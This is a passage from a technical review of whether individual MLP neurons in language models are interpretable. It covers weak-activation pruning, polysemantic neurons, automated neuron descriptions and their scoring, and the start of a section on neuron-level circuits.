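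Pruning weights permanently is even harsher, and a pruned model can still write fluently after losing much of its accuracy. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that removing 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base cut its GSM8K score from 87.64 to 28.05. The pruned model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but left out a step of the problem.

The effect of removing activations also varies with the task. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a masked text over several passes, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove 83% of activations on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but only 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Whether a reasoning model is more sensitive to pruning than an ordinary one can also depend on the task. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B tolerated slightly more pruning on GSM8K than the ordinary version, but it did worse on a test of general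 knowledge because pruning made its answers longer and they ran into the length limit.

Tigges and colleagues report that they could restore reasoning in their pruned model with double-negative activations, in which the gate value and the linear value are both negative. This implies that keeping only the strongest activations had damaged the model's reasoning. Double-negative activations are nearly always small because a negative gate value almost shuts the neuron off. A rule based on size will therefore drop most of them, however useful they are.

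Two earlier findings make this less surprising. The "again" neuron was easiest to understand when both of its values were negative. And when *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* removed the negative gate values of a few neurons, the extra errors were mostly on the words that give a sentence its grammatical structure. These findings suggest that at least some weak activations have specific functions, but that doesn't necessarily make neurons harder to interpret. If researchers can recognise the useful weak activations by their signs, they can study them as they study strong ones.

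### What the other weak activations may be doing

Many weak activations may cancel out. Suppose the 320 strong activations have a size of 1, the 3,776 weak ones have a size of 0.1, and all output vectors have length 1. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, the strong activations add up to a vector about 18 long and the weak ones to a vector about 6 long. If the weak ones all pointed the same way, they would add up to a vector about 378 long. The small rise in loss suggests that most of the weak ones are much closer to pointing in unrelated directions.

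Weak activations could still carry information together that none of them carries alone. Something similar seems to have happened with SoLU, where concepts spread over many neurons could pass through in the small activations. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to ignore them, although it ablated whole neurons and not just weak activations. In a model with 250,880 neurons, removing one neuron typically changed the loss on the model's written reasoning by 0.000024, which is too small to distinguish from rounding error. Removing 100 neurons together raised the loss in 90% of the 50 groups tested, even though adding up their individual effects predicted a fall in every group. Some of this mismatch may be measurement error, because the individual effects were too small to measure reliably. Even so, thousands of activations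 can't be dismissed just because each one has no measurable effect.

Other weak activations may belong to neurons that act as backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes neurons that detect whether something is true or false but normally contribute nothing to the model's verdict, or push against it. Ablating a core neuron made them support the verdict, more strongly as the dose increased. Such neurons look useless in an ordinary run. The sparsification test can partly account for them, because a backup that becomes active after earlier layers are pruned may be strong enough to keep.

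Cammarata's more benign view is that weak activations mostly reflect things related to the neuron's main function. If so, they would be easier to understand, but we still wouldn't know how much the model uses them.

### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to prune many models in the same way and measure long reasoning, coding and recall of obscure facts as well as average loss. If 12% of the neurons were enough for all of these, there would be little reason to worry about the rest. Researchers could also check whether adding back the double-negative activations restores reasoning in dense models, as it did in the one model that Tigges and colleagues tested.

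The result also depends on what replaces the weak activations. Setting them to zero removes both their variation from token to token and their average, which may act as a constant that later layers rely on. Replacing each one with its own average would remove only the variation. If that undid most of the damage, the model would need the weak activations to be present but wouldn't be using them to represent anything about the current text. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

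The choice of text matters as well. testingthewaters suggests testing interpretability methods on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, prompts designed to get around safety training, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that is weak on ordinary web pages might be essential on some of these inputs.

Finally, researchers could check which tokens account for the 2.9%. If the damage falls mainly on rare names and minor languages, as the superposition argument would suggest, the weak activations probably represent rare concepts, which labels based on strong activations would miss. If the damage is spread across all kinds of text, the weak activations more likely make small general adjustments, and researchers could ignore them for most purposes.

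## Whether one neuron does one job

Strong activations are the easiest part of a neuron to interpret, but two researchers can look at the same ones and still disagree about how many jobs the neuron has. The John neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on texts about password cracking and texts about the Gospels, and promotes the token "John" in both cases. A researcher who counts jobs by the topics that activate the neuron would find at least two, while one who counts by its output would find one. The neuron's place in the model's circuits could support either count, since different earlier neurons presumably recognise the two topics but the later layers receive the same vector each time.

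"John" may not be a single concept, either. One John is a piece of software and the other is an evangelist, so the neuron does one job if we count names and two if we count what the names refer to. Experiments can't settle that choice of definition, but they can test narrower questions, such as whether the model handles the two cases differently or whether a neuron ever adds two unrelated concepts at the same moment.

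### Sorting a neuron's firings by their circuits

Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron mainly by the circuits it takes part in, and treat the similarity of the texts as a secondary question. They studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in three stages:

1. They traced which earlier neurons drove a firing and which later neurons used the output. These neurons and their connections make up the firing's subcircuit.
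2. They worked out from the subcircuit what the neuron was helping to compute.
3. They clustered the subcircuits. Firings with similar subcircuits belong to the same mode.

Suppose a neuron fires on "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers. If money neurons activate it in the loan texts, water neurons activate it in the river texts, and different later neurons respond in each case, the firings form two modes. If mostly the same neurons are involved in both cases, the firings form one mode, even though a dictionary lists two meanings. The grouping depends more on the model's connections than on a reader's sense of which topics are related.

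A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, but its firings can have different effects because later neurons have gates. Suppose the vector raises the linear value of a later neuron by 2 and leaves its gate value alone. If the gate value is 3, SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the later neuron's activation rises by about 5.7. If the gate value is −10, the activation hardly changes. The gate value depends on the rest of the text, so the effect of the first neuron's output depends on context. Tigges and colleagues include two case studies of how a model distinguishes between a neuron's different meanings.

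Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal significance. The others have several modes, but few enough for the team's methods to distinguish. testingthewaters summarises this as most neurons having only one grouping, which is a slight overstatement, because a neuron with one dominant mode still has others. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

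A clustering method always returns some number of clusters, and with a coarse enough setting it would find one mode for every neuron. A low count means little without a comparison, so the team used random directions as baselines. Because a random direction mixes the activations of many neurons, many unrelated causes should drive it. If the method found one dominant mode there too, the result would reflect the coarseness of the clustering rather than anything special about neurons. The team evidently thinks neurons are more than arbitrary directions, since its summary calls them "atomic units of computation".

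One example is a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Judgments of whether two modes are related are unreliable because it is easy to think of a connection after the fact, such as that eastern Colorado gets a lot of tornadoes. The circuits give a better reason to count two modes.

Rare modes are also easy to miss. If one in a thousand of a neuron's strong firings belonged to a second mode, a random sample of 200 firings would contain no example of it 82% of the time. Even if researchers found the second mode, it would barely affect a measure of causal significance averaged over ordinary text. It could still be the mode that matters on an unusual prompt, which is why testingthewaters wants to know which documents Goodfire sampled. One of the older objections to neurons that Shone and Dunlap list is that explanations of them change with the dataset.

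The mode counts also come from a mixture-of-experts model, and the router's sorting of tokens may have kept them low. That sorting made neurons look more selective in the two models that inneratom-ai checked. The same count in a dense model might therefore be higher.

### What a neuron adds when it fires

Shone and Dunlap started from each neuron's output and tested their hypotheses about what the neuron contributes by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

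A neuron can pass the test and still have several jobs in other ways. The John neuron passes although its inputs are unrelated. A neuron whose positive pole promotes one concept and whose negative pole promotes an unrelated one would also pass, because it never adds both at the same time. The double contributions make up 1% of cases, but the share of neurons responsible could be different, since they could come from a small group of badly mixed neurons or from many neurons that each make them occasionally.

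Even so, the result is relevant to superposition. If a neuron served two unrelated concepts by having a bit of each in its output vector, it would add both every time it fired, and later layers would have to filter out the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap rarely saw output vectors that mixed concepts this way. They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If its meaning changed between layers, the same vector could do one job in the next layer and a different job ten layers later.

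They interpret the output with the J-lens, which averages over many positions and so gives each output vector at a given layer only one reading. If later neurons used the vector differently in legal texts and in recipes, the average would blend the two uses or show only the more common one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version has the same limit because it fits a separate estimate to each of several clusters of activations, then combines the estimates into a single map. Tigges and colleagues trace subcircuits one firing at a time, which can reveal this kind of difference.

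So the two studies could count the John neuron differently without either being wrong. Its output has one interpretation, but its firings might form two modes if their causes and later effects differ enough.

### Strong activations are easier to tell apart than weak ones

Another way to test a neuron is to compare the texts that activate it with those that activate other neurons, without looking at outputs or circuits. In the sort evaluation that Shabalin and Piotrowski ran, an automated judge has to tell texts that activate one unit from texts that activate another. This should be easy if the unit responds to one recognisable thing, and hard if it responds to a jumble.

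They compared single poles with transcoder features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and drew the texts in two ways:

| Where the texts came from | Neurons compared with transcoder features |
|---|---|
| Only the unit's strongest activations | About equally easy to tell apart |
| The whole range of its activations | Noticeably harder to tell apart |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that individual neurons are polysemantic over a broad range of activations, although their top activations can be as monosemantic as those of learned features. The evaluation used no human judges, and the study covers base models and mostly English text.

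Part of the gap may come from how much text each unit covers. When only the 64 strongest of the layer's 20,480 poles are kept on each token, the average pole is active on one token in 320. In a transcoder with 262,000 features, 47 of them active at a time, the average feature is active on about one token in 5,600. A unit that covers 17 times as much text will usually be broader. Even if it is coherent, a broad unit is harder to distinguish from its neighbours, just as sport is harder to tell from leisure than tennis is from chess.

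Breadth is probably only part of the explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski clustered the broader activations of single neurons with k-means and found several clusters that each made sense. This suggests that a neuron can have a handful of identifiable uses, rather than a single job or random activations. They expected small sets of neurons firing together to define these clusters, but found no connection between the clusters and the features that transcoders learn.

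In one example, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and no neuron in that layer is dedicated to red. The transcoder features at this point combine two to four neurons each, and some of these features respond only to red. When the red feature is also active, a neuron's activations form a clear cluster, separate from its other, unrelated activations.

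This resembles the three neurons for "social security" in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, but it is better evidence that the model uses such a combination. The neurons turned up in an attribution graph, which traces what contributed to the model's answer. It still doesn't show that any later neuron reads the three together, since each could separately make the right word slightly more likely. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the case preliminary, and it is one prompt. But Cammarata had hardly ever come across this sort of circuit, and it counts against the idea that every mixed neuron really represents one thing that nobody has recognised yet.

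### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron has a few separate uses, one could write a description for each. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do this with a chain of language-model agents. The researchers collect the texts from chat logs and web pages that most strongly activate a neuron. One agent writes a long explanation that keeps every plausible cue. Another breaks it into single conditions, each of which could be shown to be false. A third groups conditions with similar wording or meaning. The last agent rewrites one description per group over several rounds, checking each version against the neuron's real activations.

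They applied this to four layers in each of three models. The score in the table is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

| Model | Average concepts per neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The method finds between two and five groups for the average neuron, even among its strongest activations, but this may overstate the number of jobs because it groups phrases rather than firings. The first agent's instructions favour a long list of cues, so a neuron that fires on "because of the storm" might receive one condition about causes, another about prepositions and a third about weather, all describing the same event. Liu and colleagues mention a neuron that their method splits into causation and prepositional usage, which could be an example of this. The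 procedure doesn't check whether the groups have anything in common, and the final rewriting improves the scores without changing the number of groups.

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, about 50% more than either of the other models, but about twice as many concepts per neuron. If neurons took on extra jobs only because a layer had too few of them, Llama should have fewer concepts per neuron, unless it also represents far more concepts. It is equally possible that the agents wrote longer explanations for Llama. Llama's lower scores also mean that the descriptions fit its neurons less well, which makes its concept count less trustworthy.

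Shabalin and Piotrowski group NeuronScope with two earlier methods, PRISM and PURE, that split a neuron's activations into clusters. PRISM, like NeuronScope, gives one neuron several descriptions. PURE separates a neuron's uses by finding the circuits relevant to each, so it is closer to the modes of Tigges and colleagues. The two kinds of method can disagree about the same neuron, because texts on different topics may activate it through the same circuit.

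### A layer whose contents are known

All these studies have to infer which concepts a neuron mixes. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a layer where they knew this in advance. They trained a small model with readable neurons, compressed one of its layers into an eighth as many neurons, and looked at where the original neurons' concepts ended up.

The model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but for each token only the eight strongest activations are kept and the rest are set to zero. This forces the neurons to specialise. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to mentions of loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

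To check that this worked, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons at random. GPT-4o-mini described each one from its strongest examples, then used the description to say whether the neuron was active in 20 new texts. They ran the same test on ordinary models without the limit of eight:

| MLP layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 256 neurons | 56.5% |
| Ordinary, 1,024 neurons | 60.5% |
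| Ordinary, 8,192 neurons | 66.7% |
| Sparse, 8,192 neurons, 8 active | 86.6% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The ordinary models did badly, and even giving a layer 32 times as many neurons made it only a little easier to interpret. This weakens a simple version of the superposition argument, in which neurons do several jobs because there are too few of them. Pressure to keep few neurons active seems to matter more than the number available.

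For the distillation, the team trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons, the student, to give the same outputs as the sparse model's third layer, the teacher, for the same inputs. To measure how the teacher's neurons map onto the student's, they took each student neuron's average activation when a given teacher neuron was active and turned these averages into shares that add up to 1. If three student neurons averaged 6, 3 and 1, their shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%. They did the same in the other direction.

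About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of a typical teacher neuron's share, while about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of each student neuron's share. The student's weights also reflected this mixture. A student neuron's output vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the matching blend of teacher output vectors, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline. The results for input vectors were similar.

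The paper's example is student neuron 310, which is hard to describe as doing one job. Its four main sources are teacher neurons. One responds to "own" and promotes body parts, another responds to "they" and promotes verbs, a third responds to "together" and promotes "again" or "in", and the fourth responds to "upon" and promotes expressions of time.

The figure of 150 needs careful interpretation, partly because it follows almost automatically from the other number. If 8,192 teacher neurons each correspond to 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron corresponds to 160 teacher neurons on average. The team chose the eightfold compression, and a milder one would have given a smaller figure. The measure also counts every token on which a student neuron is active, so it includes the weak activations, where neurons look least interpretable. Finally, 150 teacher neurons need not represent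 150 unrelated concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that teacher neurons that often fire together end up in more similar sets of student neurons. On a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap), these pairs averaged about 0.29, while pairs that tend not to fire together averaged about 0.44. This pattern seems to fit recursive generalization, but the comparison can't distinguish that from arbitrary packing. If two teacher neurons are active on many of the same tokens, the student's averages for both are computed from many of the same tokens, so they will be similar whatever the student has learned.

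### Which results conflict

A neuron could easily have five descriptions in NeuronScope and still pass Shone and Dunlap's output test. The John neuron has at least two kinds of input and one output, which contradicts none of these results. Tigges and colleagues also agree with Shabalin and Piotrowski more than their wording suggests, since both groups found strong activations fairly clean. Their emphasis differs because Tigges and colleagues count mainly what the model depends on, while the sort evaluation counts weaker activations regardless of how much they matter.

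The sort evaluation conflicts more with Cammarata's view that weaker activations mostly add related things. If a Titanic neuron's weaker activations were only on texts about steam engines and other voyages, a judge should still recognise its texts reasonably well. The judge's accuracy should drop somewhat as a topic widens, but widening doesn't explain why the "red" neurons activate on unrelated texts. The two sides' evidence comes from different models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-32B, so each could be right about its own model.

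NeuronScope's counts are also hard to reconcile with the audit's estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, since both concern what activates a neuron. The audit allowed a pole with one main job to have related offshoots, which NeuronScope would count separately, and that might explain most of the gap. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure. It would help if the labellers also saw NeuronScope's separate descriptions for each neuron and said which belong together.

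The distilled layer's output vectors are blends, but this may not contradict Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure, because a blend of many parts may not show up as two concepts. A vector made of two unrelated vectors in equal amounts has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so a lens could plausibly show both. With 150 in equal amounts, the similarity with each falls to about 0.08, and the list of promoted tokens would probably look like gibberish. Researchers looking for a layer like this in a large model would therefore do better to count unreadable output vectors than vectors with two clear meanings. In Geva and colleagues' older work on GPT-2, almost two-thirds of the top tokens fitted no concept, so such blends could be common, at least in that model.

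Korznikov and colleagues' results conflict most sharply with Cammarata's compression experiment, in which he cut a layer of an image network from 480 neurons to 10 and could interpret all ten. Korznikov and colleagues compressed a layer much less and got neurons like number 310. One possible reason is that Cammarata retrained the whole network, so what the layer computed could change, while the student layer had to reproduce everything its teacher did. But the ordinary models in Korznikov's study had no teacher to reproduce either, because they learned directly from the stories. The one with 1,024 neurons per layer reached the same loss as the sparse model, yet descriptions of its neurons were right only 60.5% of the time. Those models are tiny, their neurons have no gates, and GPT-4o-mini is weak at describing neurons by current standards. The describer would be the easiest of these to change,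 since Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of the models they trained.

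## Whether a short description predicts when a neuron fires

A neuron can have several functions and still be interpretable, as long as a short description covers them well enough to predict when the neuron fires. The prediction has to hold for texts that weren't used to write the description. A large model has too many neurons for human raters, so researchers use language models to write and test the descriptions.

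### Writing and scoring a description

The standard procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started. It has four steps:

1. Run the model under study over many texts and keep those that activate the neuron most strongly. Bills and colleagues kept the top 20 out of 50,000.
2. Show these texts and their activations to another language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
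3. Give the description to a simulator, also a language model, along with texts whose activations it can't see. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds to deadlines, and the test text is "Submissions are due September 1st", with each word as one token. Three possible descriptions would lead to these predictions and scores:

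| | Submissions | are | due | September | 1st | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | |
| "Deadlines" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.96 |
| "The word 'due'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| "Names of months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.34 |

The description "the word 'due'" misses two of the three activations but still scores 0.77 because it correctly predicts the largest one. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

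A correlation doesn't show whether the errors matter to the model. Bills and colleagues therefore had a causal version too, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's predictions move:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with the neuron's average activation)

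If the model's predictions change by 0.004 when the simulated activations replace the real ones, and by 0.010 when the average replaces them, the score is 0.6. A simulator that does no better than the average scores 0. This score takes a lot of computation, so the project mostly used the correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute.

### Low scores in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and then to simulate each neuron's activations from its description. They scored each description by how well the simulated activations matched the real ones, and the average score was only about 0.15. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI noted that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

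A low score could mean that the neuron responds to too many different things to describe briefly, that the explainer missed the pattern, or that the simulator misapplied a good description. Poor descriptions were at least part of the problem, since GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote. Scores also rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

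One experiment suggests that the neurons were also hard to describe. The team started from random directions in layer 10, wrote a description of each, adjusted the direction to better match the simulator's predictions, and repeated this. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This supports the case for learned features, because the layer had directions that were much easier to describe than its neurons. But the procedure could change a direction to fit its description, which it couldn't do with a neuron. The experiment also didn't show that GPT-2 XL uses these directions.

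### One unit with three apparent meanings

OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that the sentences that most activated unit 221 of BERT's last layer followed different patterns in different datasets. In Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have given the unit a clear label and missed the other two patterns.

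Bolukbasi and colleagues then asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 units, 27 of 33 random directions and only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Across the study's four datasets, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The result for random directions helps explain the illusion. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the ten furthest sentences from another dataset show a different pattern.

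These units were coordinates of BERT's final output, not MLP neurons. They lack the privileged basis that MLP activations have, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random directions. The study is therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons, but it is good evidence that a consistent list of top examples proves very little. This also weakens any argument that relies on such lists to show that neurons are interpretable.

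### Errors in the best descriptions

Even the best descriptions from the OpenAI project had high error rates. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They read each one as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and on nothing else, and tested both parts.

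To test whether a neuron fires on text that fits its description, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. The neuron fired on 64% of these sentences. The team also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and the description covered that text 50% of the time. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

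Huang and colleagues explain how such a description can get a high score. The original scoring used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Random texts rarely contain anything close enough to the description to show where it is wrong. For example, suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. But if one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.05%, so the error will almost never lower the score.

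The test was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. The explainer was shown only strong activations, so some of the half that the descriptions missed may have been weak ones. This doesn't explain the false positives, because the neuron didn't fire even weakly in 36% of the cases where the description predicted that it would.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. For example, if a neuron represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran such tests on groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, the neurons with the best descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. The neurons described as representing numbers did better, but still far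 worse than neurons the team chose from their real activations.

Huang and colleagues took this as evidence that single neurons are the wrong units for causal explanations, and found no task in which changing one neuron was enough. But the neurons chosen by their activations had strong effects, especially in the first layer, where the best 20% accounted for 80% of the total effect. So GPT-2 XL had neurons that tracked these concepts and affected its answers, and much of the failure occurred because the descriptions picked out the wrong neurons.

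Some of the trouble comes from describing neurons in ordinary language, which can be vague. More than 30% of the descriptions in the OpenAI dataset contain the phrase "related to". It isn't clear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta or only the ingredients of a pizza. A vague description is hard to refute, and two people who test it may disagree about what it predicts.

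### Better descriptions for Llama

Choi and colleagues at Transluce kept the basic procedure but improved nearly every part of it. They collected examples from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and they described a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The two were related in one neuron, which activated with one sign on mentions of the American east and with the opposite sign on places in the Pacific Northwest.

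The biggest gain came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. Five attempts at one pole in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The worst description was about technical information and official documentation, and the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A researcher who stopped after one attempt would probably have called this pole uninterpretable. The team wrote 25 descriptions for each pole and scored them on 20 top texts and five random ones. Describing all 458,752 neurons cost about $21,000, or less than five cents each.

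On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the activations predicted from machine-written descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the actual activations. The average was 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert, who could revise them after seeing the score. However, Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on machine-written descriptions, which may have helped it predict activations from them. When they repeated the test with a larger Llama model that had no such training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The choice of simulator therefore mattered much more than whether a person or a machine wrote the description. A correlation of 0.61 means the predictions account for about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations, and 0.38 means about 14%.

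Both averages are well above the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL. As with Cammarata's 1.7% and 90%, the two studies differ in too many ways for us to conclude that the newer model's neurons are cleaner, but the increase does show that the old scores were a poor guide to how well anyone could describe a neuron in a large language model.

The scores still favour descriptions of a neuron's strongest activations. In pilot experiments with Transluce's tools, users found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Some descriptions are also too broad to be very useful. When Liu and colleagues used the Transluce method as a baseline, it described neuron 7122 of layer 20 as responding to the words "is", "be" and "it" in statements, explanations, descriptions and instructions, which covers much of English text.

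A neuron can score high even if it responds to more than one topic. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting neurons into smaller units, describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Its automated score was 0.93, while two other mixed neurons scored 0.64 and 0.79.

### Descriptions written by agents

An agent can test its description of a neuron by writing new text and seeing how the neuron responds, then revise the description, which an explainer that only reads a list of examples can't do. Atkinson and Feucht describe an earlier system of this kind, MAIA, which studied image models by generating and editing pictures. Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then tested the descriptions in several ways.

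In the detection test, a judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test because random text rarely contains near misses, which is also why five random texts couldn't expose the error about "2001". For the Colorado neuron, a judge could do very well with the description "places in the western United States", since few random passages mention Colorado, Utah or the Rocky Mountains. The test can show that a description is roughly right, but not where the neuron stops firing.

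The figure also depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where the neuron fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 firings but wrongly flag 4,995 other passages. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. If most of its errors were missed firings, its flags would be much more reliable, so the two error rates are more informative than the overall accuracy.

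The simulation test is harder because it requires a prediction for every token and measures the effect on the model. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and substituting simulated activations repairs part of that damage. Tigges and colleagues repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, which can be less than the total. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair lowered it by 0.008, a 73% repair would lower it by about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

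The result also applies only where the neuron's activations are strong. Even so, it is probably the study's best evidence that descriptions capture what a neuron does. A description that only named the right topic would give little information about which tokens in a passage matter, and errors would be most serious on the tokens where the model relies on the neuron.

In the remaining test, a model used the description to write text meant to activate the neuron. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that can do this must include something that drives the neuron, and it correctly predicts the neuron's response to new text. This partly answers Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose labels failed once the text changed.

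Someone writing text to activate a neuron needs to know only one good way to do it. If a neuron responds to ships in general and the description mentions only the *Titanic*, a passage full of references to the *Titanic* could still produce a record activation. A description that is too narrow can therefore pass this test, while one that is too broad can pass a test of telling activating passages from random text. Passing both is stronger evidence than passing either alone, although a description could still pass both if it is too broad in one respect and too narrow in another.

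### Why strong firings are easier to predict

Tigges and colleagues could describe stronger firings more precisely, and one likely reason is how a gated neuron works. Its gate value and linear value are each a sum of many contributions from the residual stream, most of which are unrelated to the neuron's main topic. Suppose a clear mention of Colorado adds 5 to both values, while everything else adds or subtracts about 1. Because the two values are multiplied, the mention gives an activation of about 25, which unrelated text will almost never reach.

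An activation of 1.8 is much harder to interpret. It occurs when both values are 1.5, which could come from a faint connection with Colorado or from an accidental sum of unrelated contributions. No short description could list all these accidental sums, even for a neuron with a single clear function, so poor predictions of weak activations don't prove that a neuron is polysemantic.

How well a description predicts a neuron's firing also depends on the texts used to write it. An explainer that sees only the top texts will do best on texts like them. Choi and colleagues found that some behaviours they wanted to understand depended on activations outside this range, which their descriptions might not cover. This may be consistent with the finding that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly its top and bottom 3% of activations. In 10 billion tokens, the top 3% would be 300 million activations.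 Twenty texts are a tiny sample of these, so an explainer may never see many of the neuron's strong activations.

### What a harder test would look like

A harder detection test would replace the random passages with near misses. For the Colorado neuron, these could be passages about Utah, a person called Colorado or a Denver sports team, as long as the neuron does not fire on them. Researchers could also use texts that activate other neurons with similar descriptions. The passages where the neuron fires should cover its whole range of activations, and researchers should report results separately for strong and weak ones. Huang and colleagues' method could supply more cases by generating everything that should activate the neuron according to its description, including rare examples.

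The test texts should also come from sources that the describing agents never used. testingthewaters suggests asking whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt. Anyone who sees "Denver is the capital of" could guess that a Colorado neuron will fire. A description would be more useful if it correctly predicted firing that nobody would expect from the text, such as firing that leads the model to a wrong answer.

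For comparison, researchers could give the same agents random directions, learned features, and neurons paired with the wrong descriptions. They could also include artificial units whose correct descriptions they already know. Atkinson and Feucht report that one automated method recovered the right description for 88% of such units, and for about 67% when the team added a lot of noise or restricted the texts the method could use. Including these units would help researchers tell whether the describer missed a good description or the neuron has no accurate short one.

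Finally, researchers could simulate many neurons at once. Repairing the damage from one neuron is easier when the others keep their real activations, because later layers may tolerate a small error. But anyone who uses descriptions to label a circuit of neurons, such as those Arora and colleagues trace, relies on many descriptions together. If a simulator replaced a whole layer's activations using only the text and the descriptions, the rise in loss would show whether the errors mostly cancel or build up.

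## Circuits traced through individual neurons

A description of one neuron can't explain how a model reaches an answer, because most answers depend on many neurons in several layers. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for what the model does on a task. Recent studies mostly built circuits from learned features, because researchers assumed neurons were too hard to interpret and a circuit of neurons would be too large.

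Arora and colleagues tested the assumption that circuits of neurons are larger than circuits of SAE features and found that they can be just as small. Neurons had looked worse than they are because of where in the MLP layer researchers took their measurements and how they estimated each unit's contribution.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should continue with "are" rather than "is". Each sentence is paired with one in which the subject's number changes, here "The parent". The sentences follow four templates, and the harder ones put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does". For each template, the team used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

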